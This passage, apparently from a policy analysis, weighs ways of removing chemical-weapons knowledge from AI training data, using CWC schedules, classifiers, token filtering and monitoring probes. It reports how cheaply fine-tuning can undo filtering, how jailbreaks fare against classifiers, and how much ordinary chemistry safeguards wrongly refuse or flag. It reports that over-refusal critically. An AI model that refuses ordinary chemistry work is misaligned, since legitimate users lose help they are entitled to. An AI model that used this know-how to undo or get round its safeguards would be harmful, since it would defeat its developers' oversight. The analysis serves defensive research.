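| Blocklist, with a classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

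Guessing would give 25 percent in both biothreat columns. The first uses the 868 WMDP questions left after the researchers dropped those that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In the second, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options. The blocklist alone lowered the second score to the level of guessing, but the first stayed about ten points above that level. The general average fell by only half a point.

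The strongest available support for list-based removal comes from EleutherAI. Its researchers report that they were surprised by how little harm their filtering did, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They used a simple word list to remove tens of millions of documents, most of them probably harmless, and the model did about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data. They made up the lost volume by repeating some of the remaining text, so the model trained on as many tokens but with less variety.

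The same table also gives a reason not to rely on a list alone. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents throughout training, the biothreat scores stayed within about a point of the blocklist-only scores, and the general average was almost two points higher. Some of that gain may be chance, because one general test moved by nearly seven points between versions. Still, deleting the documents the classifier would have kept seems to have achieved very little.

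O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They did not measure the rates on the full training data, because labelling that much text would have been too difficult, but they looked at random samples of what the filters removed. These included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer and a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring.

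The classifier had checked all of these and rejected them because the researchers had set its threshold very low. They also trained a version with a much higher threshold, which removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents, but they left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear how much of the deletion was necessary. They warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

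### How long the ignorance lasts

A filter on training data is also harder to undo than most other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. The models improved, but they still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. When the researchers gave the same training to a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of unwanted topics, that model soon returned to its original score. Even training on unrelated encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models no dangerous knowledge. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the earlier methods.

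This is a large improvement, but the standard it improves on is weak. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. Their estimate assumes that someone already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, because collecting good material takes money and expert help.

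Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected other tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Further training restored the lost performance, for about $80 with the largest model. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

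*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) is the latest attempt to make a model's ignorance last longer. Glarou and Jaggi filtered documents out of the training data, then adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removed 20 percent of the training tokens and tested models with up to 1.03 billion parameters.

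At the largest size, a model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. The DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only three at the smallest size, so DETER's advantage may keep growing in bigger models. Both numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies are hard to compare because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answers difficult questions.

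Every method in the DETER study eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what the model saw in training. False positives also do more harm with DETER because, as Glarou and Jaggi point out, any harmless text among the negative examples trains the model against that content. Deleting a polyurethane handbook leaves a gap in what a model knows, but using it as a negative example would train the model to be worse at polyurethane chemistry. A developer who combined DETER with a treaty list would need to be much more careful about what the list caught.

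### Lists in chemistry software

Chemistry software has used the control lists since at least 2023, though not to delete text. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) built ChemCrow, an assistant that connected the language model GPT-4 to 18 tools, including one that could run experiments on a robotic platform. When a user asked how to make a molecule, ChemCrow automatically checked the molecule's registry number against Schedules 1 to 3 and the Australia Group's precursor list, and stopped work if it found a match.

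Taken literally, this rule would have blocked a request to make triethanolamine, just as it blocked a request to make a nerve agent. Few people would have minded, because anyone who needs triethanolamine normally buys it. Lists may therefore work reasonably well for screening requests to make something, since wrongly blocking one does little harm.

But ChemCrow's check didn't remove any knowledge from GPT-4, which still had whatever it had learned about phosgene. Bran and colleagues also gave it another tool that produced safety summaries for chemicals, including whether they were controlled. ChemCrow is a precedent for checking requests against a list, but it provides no evidence about what happens to a model that has never read about the listed chemicals.

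Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) built the *ChemSafetyBench* test from about 1,700 chemicals. They took these from the CWC, from Japanese, European and American lists covering drugs, consumer products and transport, and from school textbooks, which supplied harmless examples. The test has more than 30,000 items about the chemicals' properties, their permitted uses and how to make them. Most of the chemicals counted as unsafe because they were on an official list.

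Yet a model needs to know about listed chemicals to do well on much of this test. In one of the dangers Han and colleagues illustrate, a user asks about the health hazards of a poisonous pesticide and gets false reassurance. A model that had read nothing about such chemicals would be more likely to make that mistake. The models they tested, up to GPT-4o, did little better than guessing on questions about properties and uses, but are now several generations old.

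Newer systems tend to consider more than a chemical's name. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety check that reviews the whole sequence of steps an AI research agent takes. In one example, each step looks acceptable, but the check blocks the sequence because the steps together lead towards a Schedule 1 chemical. The check still uses the schedule, but as one fact among several.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) relies on lists even less. Its chemical classifier follows the treaty's test of purpose. It flags conversations that connect toxic chemicals with hostile use or would help with an attack, and passes chemistry that is clearly industrial, medical, academic or defensive. A question about phosgene at a plastics plant should pass. The OPCW working group similarly suggests treating the acquisition or production of scheduled chemicals "without legitimate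 context" as one warning sign of misuse.

Lists still appear in chemistry AI. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, cites all three CWC schedules, American drug schedules, and a treaty on persistent pollutants. But the comparable safety systems now use lists, if at all, to help judge what a user or an agent is doing.

### Whether the biology result carries over to chemistry

*Deep Ignorance* shows that a model can do without a lot of text about viruses and public health. It doesn't test removing chemistry, which the researchers tried to keep. They gave their classifier chemistry documents as examples of harmless text, and they added 20,000 chemistry documents to the data for the final stage of training.

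Their blocklist was also very different from a treaty list. It included only terms characteristic of worrying papers, and a published sample is mostly specialist vocabulary from virology and immunology. Governments chose the chemicals in Schedule 3 for other reasons. Triethanolamine would almost certainly fail the 40 percent test, because text about cosmetics and cleaning products must far outnumber text about mustard agents.

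The rule of two or more terms also protected documents that used a blocked term only in passing. A filter that acted on a single listed name would delete millions of shampoo labels. A filter that required two would spare most of those labels, but it would still delete an overview of the chlorine industry that mentioned both phosgene and phosphorus trichloride. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so filters that delete whole documents can remove too much good data. Common industrial chemicals seem especially likely to cause this problem.

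O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss in abilities outside biology, but industrial chemistry is much closer to chemical weapons than history or everyday reasoning is. The DETER study gives some idea of what happens to a neighbouring subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured the improbability each model assigned to the correct answers to test questions. In their largest model, filtering out medicine raised this measure by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine, even though the researchers wanted to keep biology. Manufacturers of polyurethane or pesticides might see a similar loss in their own field while the model's general scores stayed the same.

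Removing everything on the lists might also make AI models less useful to the treaty's own inspectors. The OPCW working group recommends a secure chatbot that would give inspectors quick access to technical information, including on chemical processes and production facilities. A model trained without any text about phosgene would not be much help to inspectors visiting a phosgene plant.

A direct test in chemistry would be affordable for a large developer. The computing contract that covered all the main training runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000. WMDP-Chem, which Reflection AI used on Beam in November 2026, could measure how much weapons-related knowledge a filter removed. Researchers would also need a separate test of ordinary industrial chemistry, covering topics such as making foam, treating soil and handling cyanide safely at a mine. General tests such as MMLU could easily miss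 a loss in those areas.

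## The case for exempting chemicals by schedule or by volume

A developer who wants the convenience of a treaty list without making the model ignorant of polyurethane could use only part of the list. The simplest version removes text about Schedule 1 chemicals and keeps text about Schedule 3 chemicals. The governments that negotiated the CWC faced much the same trade-off between security and industry, and they settled it partly by sorting chemicals by commercial use. A developer who follows the schedules can rely on their judgement.

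The schedules suit this purpose fairly well. Under the OPCW's criteria, a Schedule 1 chemical has little or no peaceful use, so removing text about it should affect few factories or farms. By contrast, the forms in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) let governments report combined totals for Schedule 3 chemicals in kilotonnes (thousands of tonnes), a unit too large to be useful for a nerve agent.

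A developer who removes a model's knowledge of Schedule 1 chemicals but keeps its knowledge of Schedule 3 chemicals must still decide what to do about Schedule 2 chemicals, which have civilian uses on a smaller scale.

### Where a developer has drawn the line

No developer appears to have published a training filter that works this way. The closest example is a set of rules for filtering conversations from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer as it is generated. Either can stop the exchange. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a short set of plain-English rules about what to block and what to allow. They then used a language model to generate example conversations of both kinds and trained the classifiers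 on them.

Anthropic's published rules on chemical weapons cover help with obtaining, making or using any Schedule 1 chemical. They cover Schedule 2 chemicals only where someone is trying to evade controls, and they don't mention Schedule 3. A request about a Schedule 3 chemical isn't automatically exempt, though, because the rules can still apply to a conversation about ingredients if the aim is to make a Schedule 1 chemical. By contrast, the safety tool in *ChemCrow* (2023) checked molecules against all three schedules.

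A second list sets out chemistry that the classifiers should allow, including plastics, detergents, cosmetics, metallurgy, soil chemistry, water treatment and common industrial processes. These cover most of the civilian uses of the six chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues also found that including harmless examples based on this list in a classifier's training improved its resistance to attacks by more than 40 percent, compared with training without them. They think the examples help a classifier learn where harmless requests end. The same may well be true of a training filter, so showing it plenty of ordinary industrial chemistry might make it better at finding weapons text.

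The finished system refused more than 95 percent of attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

People asking about chemistry fared worse. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6 percent of requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level test. So the written exemption for ordinary chemistry didn't reliably protect expert chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests the problem should shrink as models improve.

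Other researchers have reused the rules. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, used them to generate and label 50,000 synthetic conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* also took its chemical training queries from the rules, although its separate classifier prompt includes a question about purpose. All of this work applies the rules to conversations rather than to choosing training text, so it provides no evidence about a model that has never read about Schedule 1 chemicals.

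Anthropic has also changed its safeguards since then. In its February 2026 risk report, it describes its production classifiers as based on this research but repeatedly altered, and calls its refusal lines "quite broad". In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sets its basic chemical and biological threshold by the scale of possible harm. A model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A chemical's schedule doesn't determine whether a model meets that threshold. The 2025 rules show that researchers found the schedules a workable starting point, but they don't show that Anthropic now considers Schedule 3 safe.

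### Three exemption rules and the six chemicals

A developer could base an exemption on a chemical's schedule, on how much of it industry makes, or on whether consumer products contain it. One advantage of the schedule is that governments have already agreed on it. Tonnage roughly indicates how much industry depends on the chemical, and a rule about consumer products would protect text the public is likely to read.

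The tonnage rule needs a cut-off, and regulators have used several. The OECD's list of high-volume chemicals started at 1,000 tonnes a year in one country, while the top band in CWC declarations starts at 100,000 tonnes for one site. The product rule also needs to specify whether the finished product must still contain the chemical or whether it is enough that a factory used the chemical to make it.

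The table applies both cut-offs to yearly world output and shows the results for both versions of the product rule. "Yes" means the rule would exempt text about the chemical.

| Chemical | In Schedule 3 | Over 1,000 tonnes | Over 100,000 tonnes | Consumer products contain it | Consumer products are made with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
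| Chloropicrin | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No | Only if crops count |
| Phosphorus trichloride | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| Thiodiglycol | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Triethanolamine | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The entries marked "probably" are judgements based on how industry uses the chemicals. There are no good output figures for chloropicrin or phosphorus trichloride, and the figure for triethanolamine covers its whole chemical family.

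The schedule rule does not exempt thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, even though it is used in pen ink and textile dyes and is not very poisonous. A developer could exempt all of Schedule 2 as well, but that would include chemicals that the treaty's members consider a significant risk. Anthropic's compromise is to cover Schedule 2 chemicals only when a request involves evading controls. This works for conversations, where a classifier can assess what the user is asking for, but a filter that only matches names cannot make that distinction.

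Phosphorus trichloride passes all three rules if the product rule covers goods made with a chemical, although governments listed it purely as a precursor. If the rule covers only goods that contain the chemical, phosphorus trichloride fails, as do phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, because factories use them up during manufacturing. A model could then learn about the solvent in a ballpoint pen but not about how industry makes sofa foam. The broader rule is clearly better for anyone who wants to protect industrial chemistry.

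Triethanolamine, a shampoo ingredient, is the only one of the six that passes the test in every column. A developer who exempted only chemicals that met every test would keep triethanolamine and remove the other five. If meeting any one test were enough, the developer would keep all six, which for these chemicals has the same result as removing only Schedule 1.

More fundamentally, tonnage indicates only how much legitimate users would lose if a model were ignorant of a chemical. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are among the strongest candidates for an exemption by volume, and they are also among the most lethal chemicals in the group. A developer might still decide to exempt them, but tonnage can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

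The schedule rule also works only for scheduled chemicals, so a developer who started from the Australia Group's precursor list would need another rule for unscheduled entries such as sodium cyanide.

Exempting a chemical does not protect every document that mentions it. A history of the First World War that mentions both phosgene and mustard gas would still be removed, because mustard agents are in Schedule 1. Much of the medical literature on thiodiglycol would also be removed even if a rule exempted the chemical, since doctors write about it mainly in connection with mustard exposure.

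### What the exemptions leave in

The obvious objection to exempting precursors is that if a developer removes text about nerve agents but keeps everything about phosphorus trichloride, the model will still contain a good deal of information about one of the chemicals used to make those agents.

A defender of the exemption can reply that ordinary textbooks cover the industrial chemistry of phosphorus trichloride, so removing it from one model would not make it hard to find. Makers of herbicides and plastics additives also need it. How the chemical relates to a weapon is more sensitive, but text that explains this will usually name the weapon, so a filter for Schedule 1 names should catch most of it.

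The strength of this argument depends on what a model is supposed to add. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measure "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a non-expert's attack plan compared with public tools such as a search engine. By that measure, a fact from a standard textbook adds very little. But they point out that a model could help someone turn scattered public information into a coherent plan with less time and skill. That concern remains even if each piece of information is available in a library.

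Deleting the textbook chemistry may not stop a capable model from organizing information for a user. That ability comes from far more than its reading about flame retardants, and the user can supply missing facts from a textbook. The argument that the chemistry is already in textbooks seems right for most industrial text on precursors, provided that the filter is good at removing the text that connects them to weapons.

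The results from Gupta and colleagues also give some reason not to exaggerate the danger. In their study, led by researchers at Amazon, non-experts wrote attack plans with and without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. This was a single evaluation before release, so it can't settle how dangerous stronger models would be. Anthropic also ranks chemical weapons below biological ones as a source of catastrophic risk from its models, though it continues to study chemical risks.

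The gap is more serious for phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chloropicrin, which are toxic in their own right. Gupta and colleagues limit their scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Their definition of a chemical attack includes the deliberate release of toxic industrial chemicals, so the threat they study extends beyond Schedule 1.

A filter that looked only for the names of Schedule 1 chemicals could keep a document about using phosgene as a weapon, along with thousands about using it to make foam. The argument from textbooks doesn't justify keeping the weapons document, because that document isn't about ordinary industrial chemistry. To separate the two kinds of document, the filter would have to check each document's content about phosgene.

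### Cut-offs and changing markets

Any tonnage cut-off is arbitrary to some degree. A model would learn about thiodiglycol if the limit were 1,000 tonnes but not if it were 100,000, even though the chemical is the same. The criteria for the schedules mention large quantities without giving a number, so they don't help a developer choose a cut-off.

The treaty's 30-tonne threshold for declaring Schedule 3 production shows that a cut-off can be arbitrary without doing much harm. When a factory's output crosses the threshold from one year to the next, the main consequence is that the factory has to start filing a declaration or can stop.

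For most of the six chemicals, the exact cut-off would matter little to a developer either. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide would be exempt under any reasonable cut-off, and triethanolamine and phosphorus trichloride probably would be too. The cut-off mainly matters for chloropicrin and thiodiglycol. Fewer people use them, but strawberry growers and ink makers would have good reason to object if a model's help depended on a round number.

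Market changes can also move a chemical above or below the volume cut-off. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have so many uses that they should stay above any likely cut-off for years, even as some manufacturers find substitutes. Chloropicrin is more likely to drop below it, because its sales depend on a few crops and on regulation. If regulators restricted it, output might fall too low just when growers wanted advice on alternatives and local officials had questions about leftover stocks.

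The schedules change much less often than production does, so a rule based on them would be more stable than one based on volume. But it would also preserve judgements about commerce that governments made before the treaty came into force in 1997. A developer could review the exemptions regularly, though how much that would achieve depends on where the safeguard is.

A company can quickly revise the rules for what a model will discuss, as Anthropic did for biology. When it launched Claude Fable 5, a classifier diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses to allow, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut diverted biology queries by about 85 percent. Fable 5 already had the knowledge,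 so Anthropic only had to change the classifier. A developer who had filtered chloropicrin out of the training text would have to put the documents back and train the model on them before it could answer a grower's question.

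## The case for removing weapons content and keeping the chemicals

Content-based removal sorts text by subject, so text about polyurethane, gold mining or strawberry growing would stay, however often it mentioned phosgene, cyanide or chloropicrin. A developer who removes text using a list of chemicals sorts it by the names it contains, even if part of the list is exempt.

A filter like this is harder to build than a search for names, but it is closer to the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon. Anthropic has already trained models on text filtered this way.

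### How the treaty defines a weapon

Under Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

This is the general purpose criterion. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless somebody has it for a permitted purpose. The Trench, an arms-control blog, explains that the criterion also extends the ban to toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet and so cannot be listed.

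People can lie about their intentions, so Article II also requires that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose. A company that says it makes insulation foam should have the chemicals that foam requires, in amounts that match its output.

### Chlorine and other gaps in the schedules

The schedules only tell governments what to declare, so a chemical can be missing from them and still count as a weapon. Chlorine is the clearest example. On 1 October 2016, chlorine gas injured 35 named people and affected dozens more in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita. The OPCW (2022) concluded that the weapon was industrial chlorine. After a further investigation, the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force was responsible. Its investigators, who are not a court, reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They had earlier reached a similar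 finding about a 2018 attack in Douma that killed 43 civilians, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

Chlorine is not on any of the three schedules. *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (OPCW, 2019) sets out those schedules with notes for non-chemists. *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, also from the OPCW, calls chlorine a "non-scheduled chemical of security concern" and notes its very wide industrial use.

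A developer could add chlorine to the list, but the filter would then catch text about drinking water, swimming pools, household bleach and a large part of the chemical industry. Each common chemical added to catch more weapons text also catches a lot of harmless text.

Riot control agents such as tear gas are another gap, this one deliberate, because the treaty defines them as chemicals that are not on any schedule. Police may use them, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. The OPCW's scientific advisers identified 17 chemicals that fit the definition, and the legality of using any of them depends only on the purpose.

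A filter that uses the schedules therefore removes some harmless documents and misses some weapons content. The table shows how it would treat some typical documents, compared with a weapons-content filter that worked as intended.

| Document | Filter for scheduled names | Filter for weapons content |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo label that lists triethanolamine | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Firefighters' guide to phosphorus trichloride spills | Removes it | Keeps it |
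| Medical paper on testing mustard victims for thiodiglycol | Removes it | Keeps it, as protective |
| Instructions for using phosgene as a weapon | Removes them | Removes them |
| Instructions for using chlorine as a weapon | Keeps them, unless they also name a scheduled chemical | Removes them |

### From a chemical's purpose to a document's content

A developer has to adapt the treaty's test before applying it to text. An inspector can investigate what the owner of a tank of phosgene plans to do with it, but a document about phosgene may have thousands of readers with different plans, and the developer can't find out what they are. The developer can only filter by what the text explains and what that explanation would be useful for.

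The check on types and quantities also has no good equivalent for web pages. An inspector can compare a company's stated business with the contents of its tanks, but a web page can be judged only by its text, which may falsely describe the page as educational.

Much chemical writing, such as a table of boiling points or a list of reactions, has no stated purpose. A filter that followed the treaty's strict default and treated every such text as suspect until proved peaceful would delete a great deal of basic chemistry. A developer who wants to keep the chemistry has to reverse the default and remove only text with clear signs of weapons content, which means some weapons content will be missed.

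The rules must also separate text that would help someone make or use a weapon from text that only discusses weapons. The OPCW's 2026 report on Kafr Zeita covers one chemical attack in more than 80 pages, including victims' symptoms and laboratory evidence. A filter that removed everything about chemical weapons would delete this report, along with military histories, advice for doctors and the treaty itself. The treaty's exception for protective purposes is a reason to keep most of this material, though a long technical report may contain a few passages that a cautious developer would rather leave out.

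### Anthropic's filtering experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. The researchers filtered the text with a classifier and trained new models from scratch on what was left.

They first compared five kinds of detector, some in two versions, to choose a way to score the documents. F1, in the last column, combines precision and recall into a single number, where 1 is a perfect score.

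| Detector | How it scores a document | Cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet flags text that breaks a set of written rules | High | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Moderate | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Compares how predictable the text is to a normal model and to one specialized in harmful text | High | Below 0.94 |
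| FastText | A very simple classifier learns which words and word pairs suggest harm | Low | Below 0.94 |
| Named entities | Measures how densely the text mentions names on a list of harmful terms | Lowest | Not scored |

A detector's F1 score is low if either its precision or its recall is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 chemistry documents, the blocklist had 80 percent recall but 4 percent precision, so its F1 would be about 0.08. The classifier, with 60 percent recall and 50 percent precision, would score about 0.55.

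Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for this comparison, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it without the usual training to refuse harmful requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The researchers did not score the list of names this way, because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

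High scores on such a test can be misleading, because harmful documents are much rarer in real training text. Suppose a detector catches 94 percent of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 would be 0.94. In a collection of a million documents with 1,000 harmful ones, it would catch 940 of those and flag almost 60,000 harmless documents, so only about 1.5 percent of the flagged documents would be harmful. A developer can improve this percentage by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more harmful documents.

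Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the researchers used the small fine-tuned classifier. They also tried adding either the prompted classifier as a second step or the list of names to flag documents in parallel. They then trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents for both.

### What a 33 percent reduction means

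The fine-tuned classifier worked best on its own. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. That is only 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33 percent reduction.

They reach that figure by first subtracting the 25 percent that a model would score by guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8. Since 5.8 is two thirds of 8.7, the filtered model lost one third of the advantage over guessing.

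This is a fair way to measure knowledge on a multiple-choice test, but with scores so close to chance, a small change in score becomes a large percentage change. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were at the edges of their margins, the reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to lose. Beam scored 62.4 percent on the chemistry part of WMDP, so it has far more, and the experiment can't show how much of it a similar filter would remove.

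On harmless subjects, the filter caused no significant drop in performance on MMLU overall, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, prose, or computer code. The mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others, but showed no significant drop at the chosen threshold. Stricter filters did most of their damage in chemistry and biology, where manufacturers and farmers would notice it.

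Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier already caught most of the documents the names would have caught. This is some of the best evidence for content-based removal, since a developer with a good classifier may gain nothing from a list. But the list was Anthropic's own, not a treaty schedule, and the researchers did not train a model on text filtered by names alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering with a word list alone lowered biothreat scores about as much as filtering with a word list and a classifier.

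The other addition, using the prompted classifier as a second step, failed. The filtered model did slightly better on WMDP questions than the unfiltered one, even though the classifier had the best F1 score in the comparison. The researchers suspect real training documents differ too much from the generated ones in the test. They also think harm may be too subtle to define in a short prompt, and that a model learns it better from labelled examples.

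Chen and colleagues do not give a separate result for chemical weapons or say how much text the filter removed. They also leave for future work the question of how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

### Removing passages instead of documents

All the filters described so far keep or delete whole documents, which works badly when a long harmless document has a short dangerous passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, describes a way to remove only the passage. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

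The researchers began by labelling individual tokens as medical or not. Nobody had a large collection of text with labels this fine, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature responds to some kind of content, such as references to health. Other language models wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones. The researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left about 600.

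A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. The label could therefore cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

This method was too slow for a full training collection, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. The final version had an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model.

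They then filtered the flagged tokens in one of two ways. With masking, the model isn't trained to predict a flagged token but still sees it as context for the words that follow. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. This is more thorough but leaves holes in the text.

### Results on medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they set the filter to remove between 3 and 50 percent of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens consistently reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

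The effect on medicine was also much larger. The biggest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or non-science subjects.

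A count of medical tokens helps explain these results. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. If those documents were of average length, deleting them would have needlessly removed about 9 percent of all the text. The document filter also missed a lot of medical text, because most of the documents it kept had at least a few medical tokens.

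A model can learn a surprising amount from scattered fragments of text. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. Some of these contained short French phrases, from which the model learned basic French. A few sentences about weapons in otherwise ordinary documents might likewise teach a model about weapons.

Filtering tokens also made it easier to train the models to refuse only certain questions. The researchers trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who removed weapons text token by token could probably still train the model to decline questions about weapons without making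 it refuse questions about foam.

Token filtering would appeal to a chemical company because it keeps more of the useful text. Suppose a 200-page manual for a phosgene plant contains one sensitive paragraph. A document filter must either delete the whole manual, including its pages on pumps, alarms, maintenance and first aid, or keep the paragraph. A token filter could remove only that paragraph and let the model learn from the rest. Masking the paragraph would still let the model see it as context for the next page, so a cautious developer would remove it instead, which would do little harm to a manual of that length.

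Token filtering may be harder in chemistry than in medicine, because words such as "catheter" are strong signs of medical text, while a sensitive paragraph in a plant manual might use the same words as the paragraphs around it and differ only in what a reader could do with the information. It is reasonable to hope that a filter could remove that paragraph and keep the rest of the manual, but nobody appears to have published a test of token filtering on industrial chemistry.

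Filtering mistakes could make a model unreliable as well as ignorant. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking answered that they get it from bullying, peer pressure and social media. If a filter wrongly classified first-aid advice on phosgene as weapons text, a plant worker might get an equally confident and useless answer.

### Detectors that react to names

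A classifier meant to take context into account can learn to rely on a few alarming words instead. It then behaves like a blocklist but takes more compute to run. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in detectors that monitor conversations for signs of biological or chemical weapons.

These detectors, called probes, read a language model's internal activity while it produces an answer. They score the text token by token, and many give the most weight to the highest scores, so one frightening word can set off an alarm in a harmless conversation. Xuanli He and colleagues, who carried out the study, note that the false alarms continued even after earlier developers included plenty of harmless specialist text in their training data.

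The new probe requires more evidence to flag a conversation as harmful. It averages scores over stretches of 16 tokens, and during training its result depends on the eight highest-scoring stretches together instead of a single peak. Training also penalizes sudden spikes in the scores of harmless conversations. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations, the new probe caught about 36 percent more harmful ones than strong earlier probes did.

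For comparison, He and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, including a chemical one that follows the treaty's test of purpose. Its instructions permit industrial, medical, environmental, regulatory and historical uses, as long as the conversation gives no guidance for an attack. Under this rule, a question about chlorine in a water plant could be treated differently from one about chlorine as a weapon.

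The new probe performed worse on harmless chemistry questions that real people had asked a chatbot than on exam questions. The score used to measure this emphasizes performance at low false-alarm rates and has a maximum of 100. On one of the models tested, the probe scored 99.9 when the harmless examples were school and college science questions from MMLU, 81.2 when they were graduate-level questions from GPQA, and 68.0 when they were the real chatbot questions about chemistry. It scored 87.6 with ordinary chatbot conversations about other subjects. A test that used only exam questions would have made the probe look much better than it was.

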